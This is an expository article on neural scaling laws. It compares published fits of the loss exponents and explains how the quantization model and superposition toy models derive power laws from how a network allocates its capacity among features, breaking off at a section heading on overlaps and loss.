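# Deriving neural scaling laws from optimal feature allocation in toy models

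## Scaling laws, features and toy models

A neural scaling law is an equation that relates a neural network's error to its number of adjustable parameters, the amount of training data and the number of training steps. For language models, the relation stays close to a power law over several orders of magnitude, so engineers can predict a large model's performance from a series of small ones. It remains an open question why the relation takes this form and what determines the exponents. One family of explanations starts with the data. Text contains many things to learn, a few of which appear often and most of which appear rarely, and a network of limited size cannot represent them all. These explanations derive the power law from the errors that would remain if a network of a given size used its capacity as well as possible.

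### Loss, power laws and exponents

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Its cross-entropy loss on the token that actually follows is −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to that token. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5, and 10.8 if the model assigns equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,257. These losses are in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The model's overall loss L is the average over a large sample of text outside its training data.

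Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured this loss mainly on transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. Where neither data nor training time held the models back, the loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α_N, with α_N ≈ 0.076,

where N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant that depends on the vocabulary. The exponent α_N gives the speed of the fall. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, so a model with a loss of 3.00 nats would go to 2.85. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters. On a graph with logarithmic axes a law of this kind is a straight line with slope −α_N. A second line, with α_D ≈ 0.095, described large models that had only a limited dataset of D tokens to learn from. For the number of training steps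 S, Kaplan and colleagues found α_S ≈ 0.76, though that exponent belongs to a separate term which they added to the model-size term.

### The constant term

Such a straight line cannot continue forever. As Kaplan and colleagues noted, the loss must level out before it reaches zero, because text is partly unpredictable. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives the simplest case, the first token of a sequence. A model has no context for this token, so it can do no better than know how common each token is overall. Later fits therefore include a constant E, the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model and dataset become. The loss above E is the reducible loss.

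The best-known fit of this kind is the Chinchilla law, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 after training over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α_N + B / D^α_D.

Hoffmann's published numbers were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published plot and found that Hoffmann's law described them badly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their refit gives E = 1.817, A = 482 and B = 2,085, with α_N = 0.348 and α_D = 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02. The exponent for model size barely changed from Hoffmann's 0.339, but the exponent for data rose from 0.285, which matters to any theory that ties the two together.

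Two careful studies estimated α_N at 0.076 and 0.35, and most of the gap comes from the constant E. With unlimited data, the refitted law gives a loss of 2.61 nats at 100 million parameters and 2.17 at a billion. A straight line through those two totals on logarithmic axes has a slope of 0.08, almost exactly Kaplan's value. Subtracting E first leaves 0.80 and 0.36, which give a slope of 0.35. In general, the slope of the total loss at any point equals α_N × (L − E) / L, the true exponent multiplied by the share of the loss that is still reducible. That share is 16% at a billion parameters. The curve of total loss therefore flattens as models grow, and a straight line through part of it understates the exponent.

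Real models behave in the same way. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues measured α_N ≈ 0.083 by fitting a power law without a constant to six models of the Pythia family, a public series of language models that share their training text. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov refitted the six losses with a constant in *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). The exponent nearly doubled, and the squared error of the fit fell by almost a factor of ten. Twice 0.083 is only about half of 0.35, and six points are few for a curve with three free parameters. But the refit matters for testing a theory, because the derivation by Michaud and colleagues concerns the loss above the constant, while they compared it with 0.083, a slope of the total loss.

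The constant does not account for everything. The refitted law gives the total loss a slope of 0.17 when extrapolated to ten million parameters, below the smallest of Hoffmann's models, yet Kaplan's straight line ran through much smaller models. Pearce and Song point to Kaplan's exclusion of the embedding parameters, the table that holds a list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. This table is a large part of a small model. They estimate that a model with ten million other parameters has about ten million more in its embeddings. When the counted parameters of a small model increase tenfold, the total therefore grows by much less, so the loss seems to depend only weakly on size. They tested loss against computing power, where Kaplan had found an exponent of 0.057 and the Chinchilla law implies 0.155 to 0.178. Starting from the Chinchilla law, they simulated Kaplan's range of sizes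 with Kaplan's way of counting and no constant, and got 0.066 to 0.069.

Newer fits mostly support the higher value of α_N, though they vary. In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) trained a grid of 134 models with up to 4.9 billion parameters and found an exponent of 0.34. Barkeshli and colleagues got 0.365 from transformers with only two layers. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) found that loss falls faster on code, with an exponent of 0.485.

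| Fit | Training text | α_N | α_D | Constant E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | web text | 0.076 | 0.095 | none |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Hoffmann's runs | 0.348 | 0.366 | 1.82 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | code | 0.485 | 0.298 | 0.22 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | web text | 0.365 | 0.503 | 2.80 |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla form | own grid of runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.75 |
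| Videau and colleagues, coupled form | own grid of runs | 0.23 | 0.20 | 1.14 |

The last two rows describe the same training runs. The Chinchilla law adds a term for model size to a term for data, treating their effects as independent. Videau and colleagues raised the sum of the two terms to a fitted power k of 0.31. The new formula predicted their largest held-out runs with an average error of 0.7%, compared with 5.2% for the Chinchilla form. With unlimited data, its exponent for model size is the fitted 0.73 multiplied by k, or about 0.23 (the table gives these products). The fitted constant, which is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data, fell from 1.75 to 1.14. They warn against reading much into the lower constant, because none of their runs is large enough for the loss to level out, so the data cannot distinguish a true constant from a term that shrinks very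 slowly. For code, a rival formula with no constant fits somewhat better than the Chinchilla form.

Small errors in the floor matter because the best models may already be close to it. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for contexts of 512 bytes, against 0.638 for Kimi-K2-Base, the best model in its comparison. By these figures, only 7% of that model's loss is reducible, and a shift of 0.02 in the assumed floor would change the reducible part by nearly half. A constant in a fit also need not reflect the unpredictability of the data. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports fits for networks that reconstruct the internal activity of a language model. A large enough network could do this perfectly, yet the fits were clearly worse without a constant. A theory of α_N should therefore predict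 a value near 0.35 for ordinary text under the usual formula, but the choice of formula adds more uncertainty than the quoted ±0.02.

### Features and their frequencies

A feature is a property of the input that a network can represent and that is present in some fraction of the data, called the feature's frequency. For example, a feature could be that a passage is in French, that a bracket is still open, or that the text is about a certain minor river. The data has n features, and p_k is the frequency of the k-th most common one.

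For words, frequency and rank follow a well-known pattern, Zipf's law, which says that frequency falls as a power of rank:

p_k ∝ k^(−s).

The larger the frequency exponent s, the more the data is concentrated on a few common items rather than spread over a long tail of rare ones. If s were 1, the tenth most common word would occur a tenth as often as the most common; if s were 2, it would occur a hundredth as often. (Notation for s varies. Michaud and colleagues write α + 1, and Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, write α.) Words are easy to count, but nobody has a list of the features of language, so Zipf-like feature frequencies in a theory of scaling are an assumption that needs its own evidence. Even deriving a scaling law from word frequencies takes further assumptions. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*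 (2025) needs one about how vocabulary grows with the length of a text and another about how the information in the text grows.

### Superposition

At each stage of its computation, a network represents the input as a list of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space, where m is the network's width. A feature corresponds to a direction in this space. When the feature is present, the network moves the point in that direction, and a later stage reads the feature by measuring how far along the direction the point lies. In a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the parameter count N grows roughly as m². The exponent α_m, which describes how loss falls with width, is therefore about twice α_N, the exponent for parameter count, for the same set of models.

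When m = 2, two features fit on two arrows at right angles, because moving along one arrow doesn't change the reading along the other. If the data contain a third feature, the network can either ignore it or spread three arrows of length 1 evenly around the plane, 120 degrees apart. With three arrows, if only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the reading is 1 along its own arrow but −1/2 along each of the other two, even though those features are absent. This error is called interference, and it occurs when an active feature disturbs the readout of others whose directions overlap with its own. A general bound that Liu and colleagues use shows that no arrangement of three such arrows in a plane brings the largest overlap below 1/2 in magnitude.

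The network can correct this error by treating negative readings as zero. This fails when two of the three features occur together, because each then has a reading of 1 − 1/2, half its true strength. Fitting three arrows in a plane is therefore worthwhile only if the features seldom occur together.

Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions, as with the three arrows. In weak superposition, the network represents only about the m most frequent features, with almost no overlap. In strong superposition, it represents nearly all n features, and their overlap causes interference. Strong superposition is clearly useful for language models, which, as Liu and colleagues point out, must represent more than fifty thousand tokens, plus any more abstract concepts, in at most a few thousand dimensions.

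### Toy models and the argument from the optimum

Theories of this kind are hard to test on a language model because neither the features nor their frequencies are known. Researchers instead use toy models, which are small artificial networks or learning problems that isolate one mechanism and are simple enough to solve or to scan fully. Michaud and colleagues built a dataset of 500 small puzzles that appear with frequencies they chose. Liu and colleagues adapted a toy model from the company Anthropic in which a network compresses artificial features, typically 1,000 of them, into 10 to 100 dimensions and is trained to recover them. Experimenters control s, n and m, so they can change one quantity at a time and measure its effect on the loss exponent. However, Liu and colleagues' model differs from a real language model: it has no transformer layers, does not predict a next token and uses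 squared error instead of cross-entropy. They have to argue separately that none of these differences changes the exponent.

The theories themselves mostly share one form of argument. They give the network a limited capacity, assume that it reaches the lowest loss this capacity allows, work out what it must then look like, and compute the loss from that. A bare example has room for exactly K features out of n. Every feature takes the same room, and each one that the network lacks adds to the average loss in proportion to its frequency. A network that held a rare feature and lacked a more common one could lower its loss by exchanging them. At the lowest loss, then, it holds the K most frequent features, and its reducible loss is proportional to

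p_(K+1) + p_(K+2) + … + p_n,

the tail sum, which is the total frequency of the features too rare to have earned a place. It remains to say how K grows with N or m, and the scaling law follows.

The optimal allocation is the division of capacity that gives the lowest average loss. Its form depends on how a theory defines capacity. In the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, a network learns discrete skills ("quanta"), each either fully learned or not learned at all, and K is the number learned. If features can overlap, the loss comes from interference between them as well as from features the network leaves out. If the network can represent features with varying accuracy, the optimal allocation gives every feature some capacity and common features more.

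The argument needs no theory of training, which is both its attraction and its main gap. Training changes the parameters in small steps that gradually lower the loss, and it isn't guaranteed to reach the best solution that the capacity permits. Barkeshli and colleagues define the loss in a scaling law as the minimum over learning rates and other training settings, so the measured laws describe only the best of the runs that somebody tried. Kaplan and colleagues found that the most efficient use of a fixed computing budget is to train a very large model and stop well before its loss has settled, which leaves the model even further from the optimum. In the toy model of Liu and colleagues, weight decay, a training setting that normally shrinks the weights a little at every step, determines whether the network ends in weak or strong superposition, even when the data are the same. The optimum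 also doesn't specify how fast training proceeds, so deriving the exponent α_S for training steps requires a further assumption about speed. Michaud and colleagues assume that the time a network needs to learn a skill is inversely proportional to the frequency of that skill.

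## The view that larger networks learn more skills, the most frequent first

The simplest account of this kind, *Learning Curve Theory* (Hutter, 2021), assumes a learner with unlimited memory and derives how its error falls as the number of training examples D grows. In 2023, Michaud and colleagues applied similar reasoning to neural networks, where a shortage of parameters or training time can also limit learning.

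### A learner with a perfect memory

Hutter started from measurements of large networks, which had shown various exponents below 1/2. When a model with a fixed number of parameters has far more data than parameters, its error typically falls with the amount of data D as D^(−1/2) or D^(−1), depending on the error measure. Hutter conjectured that explaining the smaller exponents would require data of unbounded complexity, which no finite model could capture fully.

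In his toy model, each example contains one feature from an infinite list, and a label that depends only on that feature. The features might be words, for instance, and the labels their grammatical classes. The learner stores every feature it meets together with its label. It is right whenever a stored feature comes up again and wrong whenever a new one appears. A feature with frequency p_k is absent from all D training examples with probability (1 − p_k)^D, so the expected error on the next example is

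p_1 (1 − p_1)^D + p_2 (1 − p_2)^D + p_3 (1 − p_3)^D + …

After 1,000 examples, the learner has almost certainly seen any feature that occurs once in 100 examples. It has a 37% chance of having missed a one-in-1,000 feature and a 99% chance of having missed a one-in-100,000 feature. After D examples, then, features much more common than 1/D add almost nothing to the error, while features much rarer than 1/D add nearly their full frequency. The error is roughly the sum of the frequencies of all features beyond rank K, where p_K = 1/D.

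If the frequencies follow Zipf's law, p_k ∝ k^(−s), this rank K grows as D^(1/s). The tail sum beyond it is proportional to K^(−(s−1)). The exponent is s − 1 rather than s because the tail holds so many features: between ranks K and 2K there are K of them, each with a frequency of the order of K^(−s). Putting the two steps together gives

error ∝ D^(−(s−1)/s).

Hutter derived the same exponent using an integral. In his simulations with s = 2 and s = 1.1, the fitted exponents were close to the predicted 0.5 and 0.091. Random errors in the labels keep the loss above a positive minimum and, for squared loss, add a term that falls as D^(−1), but they don't change the exponent of the Zipf term.

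The shape of the error curve depends on how the feature frequencies are distributed. With a hundred equally common features, the error falls exponentially, as e^(−D/100). If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error follows a power law, as it does with Zipf frequencies, but with an exponent of 1, much larger than most measured values. A power law alone is therefore weak evidence for Zipf frequencies. An exponent below 1 might be stronger evidence, but Hutter says he does not know whether his formula for the exponent holds outside the toy model.

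He also tried real word frequencies, from the first 20,469 words of a book in the Calgary Corpus, a standard collection of test files. A power law described the learning curve reasonably well at first, but with more data the error fell faster, because the text contains only finitely many different words. A deeper difficulty is that word frequencies follow Zipf's law with s close to 1. At s = 1 the formula gives an exponent of zero, and the frequencies of an infinite list no longer have a finite sum. If the argument applies to language models, the relevant features must be something other than single words.

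A table of stored answers is also unrealistic because it learns each answer from a single example. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) restates Hutter's result and then considers data generated by a hidden hierarchy of rules. A network can infer these rules only after it has seen enough examples to distinguish the correlations they cause. The learning curve is then S-shaped, and the amount of data at which it is steepest grows exponentially with the depth of the hierarchy. Experiments with deep convolutional networks matched this prediction. It is therefore more plausible to assume that a network needs some minimum number of examples to learn something.

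### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues make this assumption, and they replace Hutter's stored features with skills. A skill may be a fact or a procedure; continuing the text "2534 + 7261 =", for example, takes arithmetic. Their quantization model rests on three hypotheses:

1. Many natural prediction problems break down into a countable set of skills. A network has either learned a skill or not, and its performance depends only on which skills it has learned.
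2. Some skills reduce the loss more than others, which puts them in a natural order. Optimally trained networks learn them in this order, and greater scale takes them further down the list.
3. The frequencies with which prediction uses the skills follow a power law, p_k = k^(−s) / ζ(s), with s greater than 1.

Here ζ(s) is the sum of k^(−s) over all ranks k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1.

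The derivation needs two simplifications. Each sample, meaning a token to predict together with its context, relies on a single skill. The loss on that sample is b if the network lacks the skill and a if it has it, with the same a and b for all skills. A network that has learned the K most frequent skills then has an average loss of

L = a (p_1 + … + p_K) + b (p_(K+1) + p_(K+2) + …)
= a + (b − a) × tail sum.

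Replacing the tail sum by an integral gives

L ≈ a + (b − a) × K^(−(s−1)) / ((s − 1) ζ(s)).

The irreducible loss is a, and the reducible loss falls as a power of the number of skills learned, with exponent s − 1. If s = 1.4 and the network has learned 100 skills, about 12.7% of samples rely on a skill it lacks. To halve that share, the network must learn 566 skills in total.

### Parameters, data and training steps

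Each measured exponent takes one further assumption about how K grows.

Michaud and colleagues assume that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for K = N/C skills, so α_N = s − 1.

For a fixed dataset, which the network may go through many times, they assume that learning a skill takes at least τ examples that use it. The rarest skill the network can learn is then the one for which D × p_K = τ. This gives K ∝ (D/τ)^(1/s), and the loss exponent is α_D = (s − 1)/s. Hutter, who in effect set τ to 1, got the same exponent. A larger τ doesn't change the exponent, but it makes the curve less noisy, because whether a skill appears often enough depends less on luck.

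When training makes a single pass over fresh data, more data also means more steps, and the number of steps may be the tighter limit. A rare skill contributes little to the average loss, so it may contribute little to the gradient, the direction in which training changes the parameters. Michaud and colleagues therefore assume that the number of steps needed to learn a skill is proportional to 1/p_k. If the most common skill takes T steps, the K-th takes T × K^s. After S steps the network has learned (S/T)^(1/s) skills, and α_S = (s − 1)/s, the same as α_D.

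The costs depend strongly on s:

| s | α_N | α_D and α_S | Growth in parameters that halves the reducible loss | Growth in data that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 | 4,200 times | 8,500 times |
| 1.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 7.2 times | 14.5 times |
| 1.4 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 5.7 times | 11.3 times |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 4 times |

The factor for data is always twice the factor for parameters. At s = 1.4, going from 100 skills to 566 takes 5.7 times the capacity. The hundredth skill occurs in about one sample in 2,000 and the 566th in about one in 22,000, so the dataset must grow 11.3 times for the 566th to reach its threshold.

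The Pythia slope of 0.083, fitted without a constant, corresponds to s = 1.083. The list of skills would then be so long that even a network that had learned a million of them would lack the skill needed for about 30% of samples. An α_N of 0.35, as in the refitted Chinchilla law, would give s = 1.35, and a network would need far fewer skills to cover the same share of samples.

### Skills that save unequal amounts of loss

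It is unlikely that all skills save the same loss, b − a, on each use. In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues work through two alternatives. In one, each skill concerns one particular token. A network that lacks the skill falls back on the token's overall frequency and has a loss of −ln p_k, while a network that has it predicts the token perfectly. Rare skills then save more on each use than common ones, and the reducible loss is proportional to

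K^(−(s−1)) × (ln K + 1/(s − 1) + ln ζ(s)/s).

The logarithm grows so slowly that the curve still looks nearly straight on logarithmic axes, but it is less steep. For s = 1.4, the slope is 0.30 at a thousand skills and 0.34 at a million, and it approaches 0.40 very gradually. Estimating s by adding 1 to the measured slope would therefore give too low a value.

In the other case, the loss without the skill is again −ln p_k, but learning the skill multiplies the probability of the correct token by a fixed factor. Learning any skill therefore reduces the loss by the same amount, the logarithm of that factor, and the pure power law with exponent s − 1 holds again. Variation in the losses themselves does not affect this result, because only the difference between the loss with and without the skill matters.

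When savings are unequal, an optimal network would learn skills in order of frequency multiplied by saving, so "most frequent first" holds only if savings don't rise too fast as skills get rarer. They don't in the token example, because p × (−ln p) falls as p falls when p is below 0.37. If savings instead rose as a power of rank, k^g, the parameter exponent would drop to s − 1 − g. A smaller s could lower the exponent by the same amount, so we couldn't tell the two explanations apart from the loss curve alone.

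### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

The quantization model is attractive mainly because one mechanism explains both why average loss falls smoothly with scale and why particular abilities sometimes appear abruptly. At s = 1.4, only about one sample in 50,000 uses the thousandth skill. Learning that skill lowers the average loss by about (b − a)/50,000, which is too little to see on a graph, but it lowers the loss on the samples that use it from b to a. The average loss curve looks smooth because it combines many such drops. Michaud and colleagues reproduced this pattern in networks trained on artificial puzzles.

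Michaud and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the finding by Srivastava and colleagues that performance improves gradually with scale on some tasks and jumps on others. They expect a jump if a task depends on one skill, or on several with neighbouring ranks, and gradual progress if its skills are far apart in rank. This explanation can fit almost any curve after the fact, so it is testable only if someone can identify the skills behind a task without looking at how its score changes with scale.

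Forecasting when an ability will appear would be such a test. Michaud and colleagues propose doing this by estimating how often the skill would help prediction in the training text. If one skill appears at a known model size and dataset size, a skill ten times rarer should need ten times the data, whatever the value of s. At s = 1.4, it should also need 10^(1/1.4), or about 5.2, times the parameters. Michaud and colleagues do not try such a forecast, which would require a way to count how often text uses a given skill.

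### The predicted link between the two exponents

One prediction needs no list of skills. Since α_N = s − 1 and α_D = (s − 1)/s, eliminating s gives

α_D = α_N / (1 + α_N).

The data exponent should always be the smaller of the two, by an amount that depends only on α_N. Some other theories of scaling predict that the exponents are equal. Published fits allow a direct comparison:

| Fit | Measured α_N | Predicted α_D | Measured α_D |
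|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann, as published | 0.339 | 0.25 | 0.285 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, same runs | 0.348 | 0.26 | 0.366 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| *Scaling Laws for Code* | 0.485 | 0.33 | 0.298 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 0.365 | 0.27 | 0.503 |
| Videau and colleagues, Chinchilla form | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| Videau and colleagues, coupled form | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |

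In an appendix, Michaud and colleagues plotted exponents from a range of earlier studies and concluded that the results were too messy to settle this question. They did find that Hoffmann's exponents were slightly closer to their prediction than to equality between α_D and α_N. That is true of the published α_D of 0.285 but not of the corrected fit, whose α_D of 0.366 is close to the α_N of 0.348 and about five standard errors above the predicted 0.26. Most of the other fits also give a higher α_D than the theory allows.

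The prediction for training steps is wrong in the other direction. The slope of 0.083 measured for model size implies an α_S of 0.077, but Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06 on the training curves of Pythia models. This is weaker evidence, because both measurements come from the total loss and so depend on how much of it is irreducible.

Letting skills differ in how much they reduce the loss would not make the theory fit the refitted Chinchilla exponents. K grows in proportion to N and as D^(1/s), so the ratio α_N/α_D would still equal s, however the loss depends on K. For an infinite list of skills s must exceed 1, while the refitted exponents give a ratio of 0.95. The theory could fit if rare skills took more parameters than common ones, because K would then grow more slowly than N, which would lower α_N and leave α_D unchanged. Matching both exponents would take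 s = 1.58 and a number of parameters per skill that rises as rank to the power 0.66, so the hundredth skill would need about 20 times as many parameters as the first. Rare skills may well be more complicated, but if the number of parameters per skill can be adjusted to fit, the theory no longer predicts one exponent from the other.

The measurements may also be inaccurate. Nearly all the fits in the table assume that model size and data have separate effects, which the skill theory does not support. The one exception, the coupled form of Videau and colleagues, gives an α_D of 0.20, compared with a predicted value of 0.19.

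### When parameters and data are both scarce

Michaud and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their model. In their derivations, parameters and data limit the number of skills independently, so adding parameters doesn't help a network that is short of data. In practice, larger networks learn more from the same data, and engineers can use more of one resource to make up for less of the other.

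Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, use a joint law that addresses this. They study training with a limited number U of unique tokens, which the model goes through several times, and they credit the argument to a 2026 essay by Michaud. Capacity allows a number of skills proportional to N, and the data allow a number proportional to U^(1/s). If the scarcer resource alone set the limit, K would be the smaller of these two numbers. Xu and colleagues instead add the reciprocals:

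1/K = A/N + B/U^(1/s), so that L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/s))^(s−1),

with a new constant absorbed into A and B in the second formula. Suppose that the parameters and the data would each allow 1,000 skills. The formula gives K = 500. Doubling the parameters raises K to 667, though the smaller of the two limits is still 1,000. With unlimited data the law reduces to α_N = s − 1, and with unlimited parameters to α_D = (s − 1)/s. Nothing in the theory dictates how to join these two limits, and Xu and colleagues call their choice a smooth interpolation. It allows for the trade between parameters and data without explaining why a larger network would learn a skill from fewer examples.

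They also propose a more flexible version, SoftQ, with an extra constant ρ that sets how sharply the law passes from one limit to the other:

L = E + (A × N^(−ρ) + B × U^(−ρ/s))^((s−1)/ρ).

To test these laws, they trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100, 200, 300 and 400 million unique tokens. For each of the 20 combinations, they tuned the number of passes over the data, the learning rate and the weight decay to bring the loss close to the best attainable. Extra data lowered the measured loss more for larger models, whereas the additive Chinchilla law predicts the same reduction at every size. In the fitted SoftQ law, going from 100 to 400 million tokens lowers the loss by 0.26 nats for the smallest model and 0.44 for the largest. The fitted Chinchilla law gives 0.35 for both.

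Xu and colleagues compared four laws on their own grid, on the 400-million-token runs after fitting only the smaller datasets, and on a separate grid from Kim and colleagues. The comparison included a law by Muennighoff and colleagues, which modifies the Chinchilla form by discounting repeated data and surplus parameters. The typical errors (root mean square, in nats) were:

| Law | Fitted constants | Own grid | Held-out 400M runs | Kim and colleagues' grid |
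|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Skill law (ρ = 1) | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The skill law has about half the error of the Chinchilla law and one fewer constant, because s fixes both exponents. This is the best result so far for the theory on the relation between parameters and data. But much of the gain may come simply from letting the two interact. The coupled form of Videau and colleagues reduced error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 compared with the additive Chinchilla form, which did worst when data were scarce or training was unusually long.

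The formula of Videau and colleagues reduces to SoftQ when α_D = α_N/(1 + α_N). They left both exponents free, yet their fit nearly satisfied this relation, with the two sides equal to 0.20 and 0.19. That is more informative than the low error of SoftQ, which assumes the relation. But the fit comes from a single grid of runs, and the exponents shift with the estimate of the irreducible loss.

The fits by Xu and colleagues show how large that shift can be. SoftQ gives s = 1.14 and an irreducible loss of 0.31 nats on their own grid, but s = 1.59 and 2.44 nats on the grid from Kim and colleagues. If s describes how often different skills are needed to predict text, it should hardly differ between the two, since both groups drew their training text from the same collection. The estimates also differ between grids for the simpler skill law, where s rises from 1.14 to 1.50, and for the Chinchilla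 law, where α_N rises from 0.52 to 1.16. A good fit on grids this small is therefore much stronger evidence for the shape of the joint law than for any particular value of s.

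## The view that wider networks suffer less interference between features

In the quantization model, all the reducible loss comes from skills that the network lacks. Under strong superposition, a network represents nearly all the features, and its loss comes from interference between them, which falls as the network gets wider. Liu and colleagues found in a toy model that loss falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the width, for a wide range of feature frequencies. If language models behave the same way, we can infer little from the width exponent about how often features occur.

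### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the original version of the model in 2022 to study when superposition occurs, and Liu and colleagues modified the way it generates data. The input is a list of n numbers, where x_i is the strength of feature i in one example:

x_i = u_i × v_i,

where u_i is 1 with probability p_i and 0 otherwise, and v_i is a random number between 0 and 2. The features occur independently. The sum of all the p_i is the activation density E, the average number of features present in an example. Most of the experiments use E = 1. If all features are rare, about 37% of examples then contain no feature, another 37% contain one, and the rest contain two or more.

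The network computes

h = Wᵀx and y = ReLU(Wh + b).

The matrix W has one row for each feature, and the row W_i is that feature's direction in the m-dimensional space. The first step adds up the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength. The second step measures h along every direction and adds a bias b_i, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with zero. For a single output this gives

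y_i = ReLU(|W_i|² x_i + the sum over j ≠ i of (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i).

The first term is the signal, and the second is the interference from all the other features present. The loss is the squared error (y_i − x_i)², summed over the features and averaged over examples.

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a small example to show why the ReLU matters. Two features, each present with probability p and strength 1, share a single dimension. The network could reserve the dimension for one feature and always output zero for the other, which gives an average squared error of p. It could instead point the two features in opposite directions, so that a positive h means the first and a negative h means the second. It then misses the features only when both occur at once and cancel. The average error is 2p², which is lower than p whenever p is below 1/2, and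 50 times lower at p = 0.01. Without the ReLU, no readout of h can recover more than half the variance of either feature, however rare they are.

Whether superposition lowers the loss thus depends on the data. To compare both regimes on the same data, Liu and colleagues controlled superposition with a weight-decay setting γ. A positive γ is ordinary weight decay, and it leaves the rows of rare features near zero because few examples counteract the decay. A negative γ pulls every row towards length 1. After training under positive γ, most rows had lengths near 0 or 1, so the represented features were easy to count. The network represented about m features when γ was sufficiently positive and nearly all n when γ was negative.

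### Weak superposition

Suppose the network represents the K most frequent features at right angles to each other and gives all the others a row of zeros. It reads the represented features perfectly, with zero bias. For a missing feature, the output is just the bias, and the best constant guess is the feature's average strength, p_i. The remaining error is the variance of x_i. Since v² averages 4/3, this variance is (4/3) p_i − p_i², and the second part is negligible for rare features. The loss is therefore

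L ≈ (4/3) × (p_(K+1) + … + p_n),

which is the tail sum again. Only m directions at right angles fit into m dimensions, so the best the network can do is K = m. If the frequencies follow a power law with s above 1 and n is much larger than m, then

L ∝ m^(−(s−1)), or α_m = s − 1.

This result resembles α_N = s − 1 from the quantization model of Michaud and colleagues, but it gives the exponent for width rather than parameters. Since α_m is about twice α_N, a width exponent of s − 1 implies a parameter exponent of only (s − 1)/2. An α_N of 0.35 would then require s = 1.7, whereas the quantization model needs 1.35. Both accounts use the same tail sum, but they differ in how many parameters the network needs for each additional item it learns.

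When Liu and colleagues put the number of features each network actually represented into the formula, it predicted the measured losses closely. In the nine settings nearest to the ideal arrangement, which had weight decay γ near 0.5, α_m was close to s − 1. Weaker decay left some overlap between features, and stronger decay eliminated features the network still had room for. When s is 1 or less, the theory gives no power law. At s = 1, the tail sum is ln(n/m)/ln n, which for 1,000 features falls only from 0.67 to 0.33 as the width grows from 10 to 100.

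### How much directions must overlap

In strong superposition, where nearly all rows of W have lengths close to 1, a feature j present at strength 1 adds the overlap W_i·W_j to the reading of feature i. The squared error therefore depends on the square of this overlap.

For random directions, the squared overlap averages exactly 1/m. If we rotate the space so that W_j lies along the first axis, the overlap is the first coordinate of W_i. The squares of the m coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1, and for a random direction they all have the same average, so each averages 1/m. In 100 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.1 in magnitude.

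A careful arrangement can hardly improve on this average. Write all n² overlaps, including that of each vector with itself, into a square table. The diagonal entries are all 1, so the eigenvalues of the table add up to n. At most m eigenvalues can differ from zero, because the vectors lie in m dimensions. The squares of all the entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, each n/m. That minimum is n²/m. Subtracting the n diagonal entries leaves a total of at least n(n − m)/m for the squared overlaps between different features, the bound that Shi and colleagues give. There are n(n − 1) such entries, and the largest overlap must be at least as big as the root of their mean square:

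max |W_i·W_j| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1))).

This is the Welch bound, which gives the limit of 1/2 for three arrows in a plane. It approaches 1/√m when n is much larger than m. For 10,240 features in 100 dimensions, the smallest possible average of the squared overlaps is 0.0099, while random directions give 0.0100. The factor 1/m therefore comes from the geometry of the space. Training can make the overlaps more even, but it has little influence on their average square as long as the vectors keep length 1.

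An arrangement of vectors that meets the Welch bound exactly, called an equiangular tight frame, gives every pair the same overlap in magnitude. In m dimensions, such a frame can contain at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors, or about m²/2. The limit in 100 dimensions is 5,050, so 10,240 features cannot all overlap equally there.

Liu and colleagues found signs of this limit in their trained networks. Under strong superposition, the rows of W fell into two groups, one slightly longer than 1 and one slightly shorter. The longer group contained mainly the more frequent features and had about m²/2 members, unless n was smaller. The squared overlaps within this group averaged about 1/m and mostly varied less than those of random vectors. For features of nearly equal frequency, the variation almost disappeared.

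### From overlaps to loss

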